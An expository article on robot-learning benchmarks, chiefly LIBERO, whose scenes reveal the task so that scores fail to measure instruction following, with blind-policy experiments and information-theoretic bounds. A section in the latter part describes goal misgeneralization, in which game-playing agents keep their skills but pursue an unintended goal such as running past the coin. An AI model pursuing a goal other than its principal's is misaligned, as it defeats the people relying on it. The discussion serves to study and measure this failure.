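# Benchmarks where the environment alone reveals the goal and cannot test instruction following

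## What goes wrong when the scene already shows what to do

In most benchmarks for instruction-following agents, such as robots, web assistants or game players, the agent gets a task in words and a place to carry it out, it acts, and a program or a person checks whether it completed the task. The *principal* is the person or organization the agent acts for, whose stated intent sets the goal. The *instruction* is the words the principal uses to state that goal for one attempt, called an episode. The *scene* is everything else the agent observes, such as the objects on a table and their layout, a web page, or the state of a game. In many benchmarks the scene alone reveals the goal, so an agent can score well without using the instruction, and its score is not evidence that it follows instructions.

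If a table holds only one bottle and one basket, a robot told to "put the bottle in the basket" has little else to do. A robot that has learned to put bottles in nearby baskets can therefore succeed without ever receiving the instruction. It can score 100%, as can a robot that understands the instruction, and repeating the test would not distinguish the two.

Now suppose ten tasks are possible at the table, and the principal asks for each equally often. The robot that understands the instruction can still score 100%, but the one that ignores it will succeed only about one time in ten, whichever task it chooses. Hou and Zhao (2026) give the general rule in *LangGap*, a study of how far robots depend on language. If k tasks share a scene, a model that ignores language succeeds at most 1/k of the time. A high score at this table is therefore evidence of instruction following, unlike the same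 score at the first table.

### How robots learn tasks, and what the score counts

An agent's *policy* is the rule, today usually a trained neural network, that maps what the agent receives to its next action. Much recent work in robotics concerns *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), policies that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Developers usually build them on a network already trained on pictures and text. They hope that a robot using a VLA will do different things in the same room when people ask for different things. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) call this a central promise of VLAs, but object that many test scenes contain only one plausible object to pick up or one plausible place to put it. Their benchmark, *InstructMove*, is designed around this problem.

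Most of these policies learn by *imitation learning*. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, a computer records the images and the movements, and training adjusts the policy until its movements match the recorded ones. In the basic version, behavioural cloning, training looks for the policy π that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t}, \ell),\, a_t\big)\Big]$$

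where $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has observed up to time t, ℓ is the instruction, $a_t$ is the movement the demonstrator made, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for departing from it. The penalty depends only on the movements. If the images are enough to predict what the demonstrator did next, a policy that ignores ℓ can reach as low a penalty as one that uses it.

The usual score is the *success rate*, the share of episodes that end with the task done. A simulator checks this with a logical statement about the state of the world. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the program tests whether the drawer is open and the bowl is inside. It doesn't check how the robot chose the drawer. Failures are just as hard to interpret, because they all score zero whatever the cause. Zhao and colleagues point out that a robot that reaches for the wrong object has misapplied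 the instruction, while one that reaches for the right object and fails to lift it has a motor control problem.

### The four LIBERO suites

Much of the evidence on robots comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to study lifelong learning, which is how well a robot learns new tasks one after another while retaining the old ones. It has 130 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations for each. Later work on VLAs mostly uses four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The first three each vary one kind of thing and hold the rest fixed, so that researchers can see which kind of knowledge carries over from task to task. The design is reasonable for that purpose, but it becomes a problem when people read the scores as a measure of instruction following, because in three of the four suites the thing that varies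 is visible.

Goal is the exception, because its ten tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement and differ only in what the robot should do with them. As with the second table in the opening example, a robot cannot tell by looking at the scene which of the ten tasks to do.

In the Object suite, the robot always picks up one item and puts it in a basket. *TGRPO* (2025), a paper on training VLAs, lists the suite's instructions: "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", then the same with cream cheese, ketchup, milk and so on. Each target comes with its own set of distractors, the other objects on the table. A robot could physically pick up a distractor instead, and Hou and Zhao wrote 22 additional feasible tasks for these scenes by naming a different object. The benchmark includes none of these tasks. It pairs each assortment of groceries with one target, so a policy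 can learn by sight which item to pick up.

The problem is subtler in Spatial, where every task is to put a black bowl on a plate and every scene holds two identical bowls, so the instruction has to specify the bowl by its location. However, the initial placement changes from task to task, and *AxisGuide* (2026), a robot vision paper that uses the suite for training, marks a typical region of the table for the target bowl in each of the ten tasks. A policy can recognise the layout and go to the bowl that the demonstrator picked up in that layout, without understanding "next to" or "between".

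Long has ten longer tasks, which Liu and colleagues took from a more varied set of 100. The objects and surroundings differ so much across the ten that the scene is largely enough to identify the task.

A scene can therefore reveal the goal even when it permits several tasks, if the training demonstrations always pair it with the same one. That task is the *scene's own task*, and a policy that has learned to perform it whenever it sees the scene will pass any test that keeps the pairing. Hou and Zhao observe that LIBERO typically has one task per layout. They count only ten LIBERO tasks that share a scene, the same number as in the Goal suite.

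The LIBERO paper contains a hint of this problem. In one experiment on Long, Liu and colleagues replaced the instruction with a bare label such as "Task 5", passed through the same text encoder. The robot learned about as well as before, scoring 0.33 overall with the label and 0.32 with the real sentence. Two other encoders made no significant difference either. Their explanation is that the encoded sentences only served to tell the tasks apart. That seems right, but the experiment cannot establish whether the policy needed even the label, since on Long the scene alone would mostly have been enough to identify the task.

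### Why it matters, and two faults that resemble it

An agent that infers its goal from its surroundings does what is usual there. Often that is what the user wants, so the habit can go unnoticed. Suppose that in every demonstration, the mug by the sink went into the sink. A user then asks the robot to put the mug on the shelf because it is already clean. A policy that has learned to choose its task from the scene alone will put the mug in the sink, and the better its motor skills, the more reliably it will do so. The test results would not have warned the user, because the test never included a request for anything other than the usual action.

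Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that one robot architecture carried out the instructed task on 97% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task, but on 0% in scenes where the layout itself identified a task.

When the scene and the instruction always agree, a high score does not show that a model can follow instructions. A model that lets context overrule what the principal said can score as well as one that uses context only to fill in what the principal left out. People rely on context too, and a good assistant should. If someone says "put that away" while pointing at the milk, the fridge is a sensible guess. In some jobs, such as a sorting station with a single routine, the surroundings settle the task every time, so the success rate measures exactly what a buyer needs to know.

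This fault differs from two others that also produce misleading scores. The first is a grader that an agent can trick, or that passes work nobody did. On some tool-use benchmarks, for example, trivial agents pass tasks without attempting them. In the bottle scene, the grader is correct, because the bottle is in the basket. The second fault is an instruction too vague to settle the goal. "Tidy the table" leaves even an attentive agent guessing, and it is unfair to mark the agent down for guessing wrong. "Put the bottle in the basket" is clear, but redundant in that scene. A robot that never received the instruction would still pass with a stricter grader or more carefully worded instructions. The benchmark instead needs to change the set of things the principal might ask for in a given scene.

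Zhao and colleagues turn this into a formal condition. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of plausible candidate goals in an episode, and $g^*$ the goal that the instruction specifies. They require

$$|\mathcal{G}| \ge 2, \qquad g^* \in \mathcal{G}, \qquad \text{only } g^* \text{ matches the instruction.}$$

The first clause rules out the table with one bottle, and the last rules out "tidy the table". But the condition is a little too weak when applied to single episodes. A Spatial scene would seem to pass, because it has two bowls within reach and an instruction that fits only one of them. Yet a policy that has memorized the layouts from training can pick the right bowl without the instruction. To test instruction following, the scene would have to leave both bowls as plausible targets for someone who had watched all the demonstrations but could not hear the request.

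### Earlier cases in child psychology and visual question answering

Psychologists met the same difficulty in testing small children. In 1973 Eve Clark published experiments on how children come to understand "in", "on" and "under". *Children's Understanding of Relational Terms* (Gatlin, 1976), a dissertation that built on her work, reports that an experimenter would ask a child to place one object, such as a toy animal, in relation to another, such as a crib. The children appeared to follow two rules regardless of the preposition. If the second object was a container, they put the toy in it. Otherwise, if it had a flat surface, they put the toy on it. A child who followed these rules but knew none of the three words would always get "in the crib" and "on the table" right, and always get "under" wrong. An experimenter who tested only the first two requests would wrongly conclude that the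 child understood "in" and "on".

Later studies complicated this picture in a way that also matters for robots. Bernstein (1984), in *Non-linguistic responses to verbal instructions*, repeated the design with objects the children had never seen. The younger children again seemed to rely on such strategies, which supported Clark against several critics. But the children showed more understanding when they only had to point to an arrangement than when they had to place the objects themselves. Another experiment, *Constructing Favourable Conditions for Measuring the Young Child's Understanding of the Terms*, began with an activity meant to make all three placements equally likely. Children aged 18 months to three years who did this activity then performed markedly better than those who skipped it. So a setting that favours one placement can hide understanding as well as give a false appearance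 of it, and a child who ignores the preposition there may still know something about what it means.

The best-known precedent in machine learning is the reverse problem, where the words gave away the answer without the picture. It comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a photograph. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that for questions in a popular dataset beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest or looking at the picture scored 87%. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Part of the cause was that people looked at the picture as they wrote the questions, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one.

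To fix this, workers took each question and picture and looked through 24 similar pictures for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that sees only the question must give the same answer for both pictures, so it gets at least one wrong. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already done this for yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes, which are easy to change. Photographs were harder to pair. Workers could find no suitable match for 22% of the questions, such as one about the colour of a banana, which needed a picture of a banana that wasn't yellow. For about 9% of questions, the two pictures ended up with the same answer.

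Even so, a model given only the questions scored 48% when trained and tested on the original dataset and 43% when trained and tested on the balanced one. The drop may have been small because a model can still get one picture in each pair right by guessing, and some questions were never paired. The best model Goyal and colleagues tested with both pictures and questions, trained on the original data, scored 60% on the original questions and 54% on the balanced ones, which suggests that some of its apparent visual skill came from the wording of the questions.

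They also explain that making every answer equally common across the whole dataset would not have been enough, because a model could still learn that questions starting "Is there a clock" nearly always have the answer "yes". The answers have to vary for each question, just as the goals in a robot benchmark have to vary for each scene. LIBERO's Object suite has ten different goals in equal numbers, but each scene always comes with the same goal.

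## How much an instruction can matter, by information theory

Information theory can measure how much the goal varies within a scene, and this variation limits how strongly an agent's actions can depend on the instruction in a given dataset.

*Entropy*, written H, measures uncertainty. If the instruction is equally likely to be any of k sentences, its entropy is log₂ k bits. Ten possible instructions give about 3.3 bits, two give 1 bit, and an instruction that is certain in advance gives 0 bits. *Conditional entropy*, H(instruction | scene), is the average uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. It is zero for the table with one bottle and one basket, because an onlooker could predict the request.

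*Conditional mutual information*, I(instruction; action | scene), is how much knowing the robot's action reduces the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. It is zero if the robot does the same thing whatever the instruction. If the robot responds to ten equally likely instructions with ten different actions, the action removes all of that uncertainty, which is about 3.3 bits.

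Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use these quantities to explain why robots trained on typical data may ignore language. With ℓ for the instruction, a for the action and v for what the camera shows, they write

$$I(\ell; a \,|\, v) = H(\ell \,|\, v) - H(\ell \,|\, v, a) \le H(\ell \,|\, v)$$

In the equality, the information the action gives about the instruction is the uncertainty about the instruction before seeing the action minus the uncertainty after. The inequality holds because the subtracted term cannot be negative. If the scene fixes the instruction, both sides of the inequality are zero, so even a perfect demonstrator's actions reveal nothing about the instruction that the scene had not already revealed. Lian and colleagues think this is common, because operators usually collect robot data by repeating one task in a fixed scene. When a cabinet is in view, for example,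 the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet".

One complication is that the entropy of the instruction also counts differences in wording. If people phrase the same request in ten equally common ways, H(ℓ | v) is 3.3 bits even though the scene fixes the goal. It is therefore better to count goals than sentences. *RoboFollow* (2026), a robot benchmark, does this by giving all paraphrases of a task the same label. If every task has equally many demonstrations, its *scene entropy* is

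$$H_{\text{scene}} = \sum_s \frac{K_s}{K} \log_2 K_s$$

where $K_s$ is the number of tasks that share scene s and K is the total number of tasks. RoboFollow has 75 tasks in six scenes, which gives at least 3.6 bits however the tasks are divided among the scenes.

In LIBERO, the instruction can add 3.3 bits of information about the task in the Goal suite, and none in Spatial and Object if each layout identifies its task. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) examines the suites' task files and finds that the ten Long tasks use nine scenes. Two tasks share a living room and differ in which two objects go into the basket, so the instruction can add 0.2 bits in Long. The average over all forty tasks is about 0.9 bits.

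Details irrelevant to the task can also reveal the goal. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) uses mutual information to study large robot datasets that combine many smaller ones. It attributes shortcuts to a lack of variety within each smaller dataset and large differences between them. If one laboratory recorded only drawers and another only cups, the background alone could identify the task.

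### What a policy loses by ignoring the instruction

Lian and colleagues also express the argument with Bayes' rule. The ideal policy is

$$\pi(a \,|\, v, \ell) = p(a \,|\, v) \times \frac{p(\ell \,|\, v, a)}{p(\ell \,|\, v)}$$

Here p(a | v) is how often demonstrators take action a in this scene, across all instructions. The rest of the formula is a ratio that adjusts this probability for the instruction given. Suppose ten tasks are equally common at a table and the instruction is "open the drawer". That instruction accompanies every episode in which the demonstrator opens the drawer, but only a tenth of all episodes at the table. The ratio is 1/0.1, so the probability of opening the drawer rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1. At the table with one bottle, the instruction has probability 1 whether or not the action is known, so the ratio is 1 and the probability of each action stays at p(a | v).

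Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, make a similar argument in terms of training loss. They assume that H(ℓ | v) is at most some small number ε. The mutual information also equals H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ), which is the gap between the lowest loss a policy can reach without the instruction and the lowest it can reach with it. Therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{with}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{without}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{with}} + \varepsilon$$

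The inequality thus shows that a policy that ignores language can fit the data almost as well as one that uses it. Xu and colleagues conclude that training will settle on the policy that ignores language, because it is simpler, but that doesn't follow from the inequality.

The argument for assuming a small ε also needs care. Each demonstration pairs many video frames with one instruction, and frames from different tasks rarely look alike, so most frames identify the task. This can be true even in the Goal suite, where all ten tasks start from the same image, because the picture shows which task is under way once the arm is moving towards the stove, for example. Averaged over all frames, the instruction may therefore reduce the loss only slightly. But a robot without it still has to guess at the start, and a wrong guess ruins the episode, so a small difference in loss can go with a large difference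 in success. The more relevant quantity for a benchmark is how well the opening scene predicts the goal.

### The blind ceiling

The *blind ceiling* is the highest success rate any policy could reach on a benchmark without the instruction. Let p(s) be the share of test episodes that use scene s, and p(g | s) the share of those in which the principal wants goal g. Without the instruction, a policy attempts each goal with some probability q(g | s), which cannot depend on what the principal wants in that particular episode. If it carries out every attempt perfectly, its success rate in the scene is the sum of q(g | s) p(g | s) over all goals. This is a weighted average of the goals' probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Averaging over scenes gives the ceiling:

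$$C = \sum_s p(s)\, \max_g\, p(g \mid s)$$

If every scene has k equally likely goals, C is 1/k, the limit that Hou and Zhao state. If the principal wants one goal 70% of the time, a second 20% and a third 10%, C is 70%, which a policy reaches by always attempting the most common goal.

A policy that imitates demonstrations may do worse than that. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy without language as a mixture that attempts each goal about as often as demonstrators pursued it in that scene. In the example with three goals, such a policy would succeed 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time.

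Chen and colleagues' experiments also suggest a way to estimate the ceiling. They trained part of the network to identify the task, then measured its accuracy on the first image of each test episode. Without the instruction, its accuracy was 8.6% on LIBERO's Goal suite, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and the policy's success rate was similar. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of fifty tasks for two-armed robots, its accuracy was more than 99.9%, so the first image was practically enough to identify the task.

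The formula assumes the robot attempts only one task per episode. If the time limit is generous and the grader passes an episode as soon as the goal is met, a robot could open the drawer, then turn on the stove, and so on until it happened to complete the right task. With time for three of ten equally likely tasks, it could succeed 30% of the time.

For LIBERO, suppose that the scene identifies the task in three suites and that Goal has ten equally likely tasks in one scene. The ceiling is then

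$$C = \frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1}{4} = 77.5\%$$

Two of the Long tasks share a living room, which lowers the average success rate that a robot with perfect motor skills could reach without instructions to 90% on that suite and 75% overall.

### Correcting a score for the ceiling

A simple correction rescales a success rate S so that the blind ceiling becomes 0 and perfect performance remains 1:

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{S - C}{1 - C}$$

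This figure and those that follow are arithmetic on published scores, not an established measure. With a ceiling of 77.5%, an average LIBERO score of 95% becomes (95 − 77.5)/(100 − 77.5), or about 78%.

Applying the correction to an average over suites can hide a model's use of instructions, however. Chen and colleagues list the scores of OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters, as 84.7% on Spatial, 88.4% on Object, 79.2% on Goal and 53.7% on Long. On Goal, where the ceiling is 10%, its corrected score is (79.2 − 10)/90, or 77%, so it clearly uses the instruction there. But its average of 76.5% is below the ceiling for the four suites together, which gives a corrected score of about −4%. The average is low largely because of failures on Long, where language hardly matters.

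The correction is therefore best applied to each suite separately. On Spatial and Object the ceiling is 100%, so the formula divides by zero. An undefined result is appropriate there because no score on those suites is evidence of instruction following. Where the ceiling is lower, a score above it shows that the policy used the instruction, as long as there were enough episodes to rule out luck. A score below the ceiling doesn't show that the policy ignored the instruction, because a robot can follow instructions and still fail through poor motor control.

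### Predictable goals in training and in testing

The blind ceiling is the score of an ideal guesser that has full information about what the principal usually wants in each test scene, so it depends only on the test. A real policy has to learn this information from the training data, so those data matter too. The goal can be predictable from the scene in training, in testing, in both, or in neither.

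**Predictable in both.** This is the situation in Spatial and Object. A high score shows that the robot recognises the scene and has the motor skills for the task, and a low score suggests a problem with one or the other. Neither shows whether the robot follows instructions. Hou and Zhao created this situation by fine-tuning π0.5, a widely used VLA, on a new task in a familiar scene. Its success rate on the task rose from 3.75% to 90% after fine-tuning on 56 demonstrations of that task alone. They attribute the improvement to memorization, not to a better understanding of language.

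**Ambiguous in both.** In LIBERO's Goal suite, a score well above the ceiling shows that the policy uses the instruction to choose among tasks it has practised. It may still treat each sentence as an arbitrary label, like the "Task 5" labels in the LIBERO experiment, so testing whether it understands the words requires new instructions. A low score is harder to interpret, because a policy can identify the task and still fail to carry it out. One of Chen and colleagues' policies identified every Goal task correctly when given the instruction, but completed only 37% of them.

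A policy that has seen only one task per scene in training can predict the task from the scene alone. Hou and Zhao's 59 new tasks for LIBERO scenes make the scene ambiguous at test time. A high score on them is especially strong evidence of instruction following, because the policy has to depart from what it practised in that scene. A low score could mean that it ignored the instruction or that it couldn't perform an unfamiliar movement. π0.5 completed 21% of episodes on the new tasks and 94% on the original ones, and these totals alone do not separate the two explanations. Recording what the robot did instead helps, since completing the task it practised in that scene suggests habit.

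Suppose a robot practises many tasks in shared scenes and is then tested at a table with one bottle and one basket. A high score doesn't show that it used the instruction, since there is only one thing to do, and a low score mostly points to poor motor skills. Now suppose each test scene allows ten tasks, but the test always asks for the same one. The blind ceiling, which is the best score possible without the instruction, is still 100%, because someone who knew the test could build a policy that always did that task. But a policy that had practised all ten equally could only guess without the instruction. Consistently high scores across many such scenes would therefore be evidence that it used the instruction, despite the 100% ceiling. A low score could mean that it misunderstood the request or failed to carry it out.

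### Two rules that fit the same demonstrations

When the scene predicts the goal throughout training, "do what the instruction says" and "do what is usual in this scene" fit the data equally well, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not distinguish between them. This is *underdetermination*, where the evidence fits more than one hypothesis.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which studies whether training can make AI systems honest. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training condition. They prove that if the two goals call for very different behaviour outside training, and the training method might produce any policy that does well in training, then it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. This outcome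 is possible but not guaranteed, because the data don't determine which policy training will find.

Other factors then determine how a policy responds to a new instruction, such as the network's design, its earlier training and which rule is easier to learn. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several policies fine-tuned on LIBERO. When the instruction named a different object in a Spatial scene, success ranged from 0% to 62%. The policies differed in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause, but it shows that policies trained on these scenes can respond very differently to a new instruction.

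The best-known demonstration of this problem is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it as an example. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agents received no instruction and learned by trial and error, with a reward only for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles. They called this *goal misgeneralization* because the agents kept their skills in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal.

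Langosco and colleagues measured how often agents would hit an invisible coin by accident, which is close to a blind baseline. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicted, so they had not learned to ignore it completely. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it.

Later work examined how much variation is enough. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins throughout the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions can fail to help. Suppose the wrong goal leads to bad behaviour in a share α of training levels, and an agent can lose at most 1 point per level. An agent pursuing the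 wrong goal then loses at most α points on average. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε points of the best possible average can still produce an agent with the wrong goal.

In their maze games, ordinary training needed such levels to make up about 10% of the total in two games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Training more often on the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score usually reduced the share needed. Hou and Zhao saw a possible parallel in robots. A policy fine-tuned on five new tasks and one original task succeeded on 28% of attempts at the new tasks, but only 4% when the training data included all forty original tasks. The larger mixture also left less training time for each new task, which may explain some of the drop.

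An agent can sometimes separate the two goals without more rewards. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, an agent continued learning in levels where the coin had been moved. It learned to go for the coin even though it received no reward information in those levels.

It is harder to predict which goal an agent will learn when its training doesn't distinguish between the possible goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of cases, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences in mazes with coloured shapes and found that shape generally mattered more than colour, and that preferences learned in a first stage of training could persist after a second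 stage with a different goal. These are small, artificial settings, but they show why success on the training task is a poor guide to what an agent will do when cues such as colour and shape conflict.

### What the bound does not predict

The mutual-information bound describes a dataset. It does not determine what a particular network will do when the instruction and the scene conflict, because the dataset contains no such conflicts. Bayes' rule does not determine this either, because if training always paired a scene with one instruction, every other instruction has probability zero in that scene, and the formula divides zero by zero.

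Lian and colleagues write that the missing information prevents a model from learning any dependence on language beyond what the scene already captures. This is too strong if it refers to everything a trained robot can do. Training on demonstrations in predictable scenes neither rewards nor penalises attention to the instruction. A VLA might have learned to use language during pretraining, or from other scenes in the same dataset, and still fit these demonstrations perfectly.

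Xie and Alanwar kept LIBERO scenes unchanged but gave the robot the instruction for a different task that was possible in the same scene. On the Object suite, one policy completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's original task in 30%, and neither in 42%. A policy that relied only on the scene would have kept doing the original task, so this one responded to the new instruction, but it usually failed to carry it out.

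## Robot arms trained without instructions

Researchers can calculate the blind ceiling if a benchmark's task files show which goals share a scene. Often the files are not enough, because a task may also have its own lighting, camera angle or clutter that nobody recorded. Researchers can then estimate the ceiling by training the same policy twice on the same demonstrations, once with the instructions and once without, and comparing the success rates. The policy trained without instructions is an *instruction-blind policy*. Apart from luck, it cannot beat the ceiling, so its score is a lower limit on how much of the benchmark an agent can pass without the instruction.

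Training a policy without instructions pushes it to learn whatever the scene reveals about the goal. Deleting the instruction from a policy trained with instructions would be quicker, but an empty instruction is unfamiliar to that policy and may make it perform worse.

### LIBERO with and without language

Lian and colleagues ran this comparison in three pilot experiments. Their policy connects Qwen3-VL, a pretrained vision-language model with four billion parameters, to a network that generates movements. For LIBERO, they trained one policy on all four suites and tested it on 500 episodes per suite. The table compares their results with the ceilings calculated from the number of tasks per scene.

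| Suite | Blind ceiling | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 100% | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 100% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 90% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 10% | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| Average | 75% | 96.5% | 71.4% |

On the Spatial, Object and Long suites, the policy trained without instructions matched or came close to the same policy trained with them. On Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, it did no better than guessing. OpenVLA receives instructions but scores lower than this policy on the first three suites, so a ranking based on those suites would place OpenVLA below a policy that cannot take instructions.

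On Spatial, the layout was mostly enough for the blind policy to choose between the two bowls correctly. It succeeded nine times in ten, while a policy that picked a bowl at random would succeed about half the time. The task files can give the impression that this choice requires an instruction, and *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* lists it as something that language must supply.

The blind average of 71.4% is 3.6 points below the ceiling of 75%. The ceiling assumes perfect motor skills, which neither copy has. Even the copy with instructions failed 8% of the Long episodes. If the blind copy guessed as well as possible and was otherwise equally skilled, its score on each suite should be roughly that suite's ceiling multiplied by the other copy's success rate. That gives 97.8% on Spatial, 98.8% on Object, 82.8% on Long and 9.7% on Goal, for an average of 72.3%, which is within a point of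 the real figure.

That agreement is partly luck. The blind copy did 7.6 points worse than this estimate on Spatial and 3.2 points better on Long. The Spatial shortfall is most likely because some layouts look alike. A policy that cannot tell two of the ten layouts apart will do the wrong task in about half the episodes for that pair, which lowers the Spatial score by ten points. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this when they plotted their own blind policy's internal representations. A few Spatial tasks merged in the plot, as did a few Long ones, while the Object tasks stayed separate. The higher score on Long may be chance, or the robot may sometimes have put more than two items in the basket in the living room shared by two tasks. That could still count as success, because the goal conditions require only that the named items are inside.

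### Kitchens, and a move from real to simulated scenes

Lian and colleagues' result on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, is harder to interpret. A humanoid robot does 24 tasks, such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it. The blind policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, and the policy with instructions 47.8%. Each policy had 50 trials per task, or 1,200 in all, so chance could plausibly produce a gap of three points. Two other policies built on the same vision-language model received instructions but scored lower than the blind one, at 43.9% and 39.0%. Lian and colleagues say the gap is small because the training and test scenes are very similar.

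The gap between the two policies was much larger on some tasks than on average. The policy trained without instructions did better than the one trained with them on ten tasks, worse on thirteen and equally well on one. It succeeded in 26% of trials at moving an object from a plate to a bowl, compared with 60% for the policy trained with instructions, and in 20% compared with 56% at moving one from a cutting board to a tiered basket. Gaps that wide are unlikely to be chance, even with 50 trials each, so the instruction may well matter on those tasks. Differences between the two training runs could also contribute, since Lian and colleagues took the score with instructions from the developers of the software they used.

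Even the policy with instructions failed more than half the time on RoboCasa, so the blind policy's score shows only that the highest possible score without instructions is at least about 45%, and it could be far higher. If the two policies had equal motor skills, and the one with instructions always attempted the right task, the blind one must have attempted the right task about 93% of the time.

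For the last pilot, Lian and colleagues trained policies with and without instructions on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large collections of demonstrations by real robots in varied surroundings. The action loss, which measures the error in the predicted movements, was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They then used the simulator SimplerEnv to test both policies on four tasks, such as putting a spoon on a towel. The policy trained without instructions had a success rate close to zero, while the one trained with them reached 55.2%.

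They conclude, plausibly, that the blind policy had learned to recognise tasks by incidental features such as lighting and background, which let it fit the training data but were useless in the simulator. However, they call the two losses comparable, even though 0.13 is about 60% higher than 0.08. Training loss is also a poor guide to success. In Chen and colleagues' LIBERO experiments, the policy with instructions finished training with a higher loss than its blind counterpart but succeeded far more often.

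Lian and colleagues present the three pilots as evidence that standard VLAs often ignore language, a problem they call an "illusion of instruction following". The SimplerEnv result is evidence against this. The ordinary policy succeeded in more than half its attempts in the same unfamiliar scenes that the blind policy faced, so training with instructions had taught it something that the blind policy lacked.

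### A small policy that also names the task

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with CoRP, a policy with only 48.9 million parameters and no vision-language model. Small separate networks encode the images and the sentence. For the blind version, they removed the sentence encoder and fed the rest of the network a learned constant instead. Training on LIBERO took about eight hours, so a benchmark designer could easily run this check before release.

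On the Goal suite, success fell from 95.8% to 9.2% without language. No other suite fell by more than 11.2 points, and Object rose from 99.4% to 100%. The average without language was therefore between about 70% and 73%, close to the 71.4% that Lian and colleagues obtained with a network about eighty times larger. Because two such different policies scored about the same, the result probably reflects the benchmark more than either policy.

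Chen and colleagues use a *task-classification head* to check whether CoRP can identify the task. This extra output predicts the task from the average of the network's visual features. During training, a small penalty for wrong predictions encourages those features to carry information about the task. The head does not affect the robot's movements at test time, and Chen and colleagues score its prediction only on the first image, before the arm has moved.

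Without instructions, the head's accuracy closely tracked the success rate on every LIBERO suite, including Goal, where both were close to chance. With instructions, the head was right every time on all four suites. The blind policy therefore failed on Goal because it could not identify the task, and a loss of motor skill isn't needed to explain the failure. However, the penalty also trains the blind policy to associate each scene with its task, so this baseline may be slightly stronger than one trained on movements alone.

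Lian and colleagues also measured how predictable the task is in another way. They gave their models images from Goal and calculated how improbable the correct instruction was under each model. The result was 8.5 nats per token for the ordinary model and 9.5 for their improved model, where a nat is about 1.4 bits and a token is a word or part of one. They took the ordinary model's lower figure as a sign of overconfidence. But Goal has only ten instructions, so a model that had memorised them and guessed at random would average 2.3 nats for a whole sentence. Both models were much worse than that at predicting the wording, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the scene reveals the task. The classification head avoids this problem because it chooses among tasks instead of producing sentences.

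On the two-armed tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, CoRP scored slightly higher without language. Its success rate rose from 75.78% to 78.50% in the Clean setting and from 73.36% to 76.06% in the Randomized setting, which varies textures and lighting and adds distracting objects. Each figure rests on 5,000 trials, so luck in the test episodes is unlikely to explain the gains. But Chen and colleagues used a single random seed for training, and two runs of the same recipe can differ by a few points, so the safer conclusion is that the instruction gave no measurable help.

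Making a benchmark's scenes more varied won't necessarily fix it. In Randomized, the blind policy's head still identified the task almost every time, because new textures and lighting do not change which task goes with which objects. The blind policy also outscored three VLAs that Chen and colleagues list as receiving instructions, including π0.5 at 43.0% in Clean and 43.8% in Randomized. The VLAs' scores come from other papers, so training may account for some of the difference.

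### When the blind policy fails

A low blind score is weaker evidence than a high one. In SimplerEnv, for example, the four tasks involve different objects, so someone who knew the list could recognise each task by sight, and the highest possible blind score is probably close to 100%. But the blind policy scored almost zero because it could not cope with the simulated scenes. A weak image encoder could also lower a blind score by missing clues to the task. When Chen and colleagues kept CoRP's image encoder fixed during training, its LIBERO average with instructions fell from 97.0% to 77.2%.

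Researchers in language processing met this problem earlier. They call a model that sees only part of its input a *partial-input baseline*. In natural language inference, one of their standard tasks, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained on the hypotheses alone does much better than chance, because the people who wrote the sentences left patterns in them. When such a baseline failed on a dataset, or on part of one, researchers often came to treat that data as genuinely difficult.

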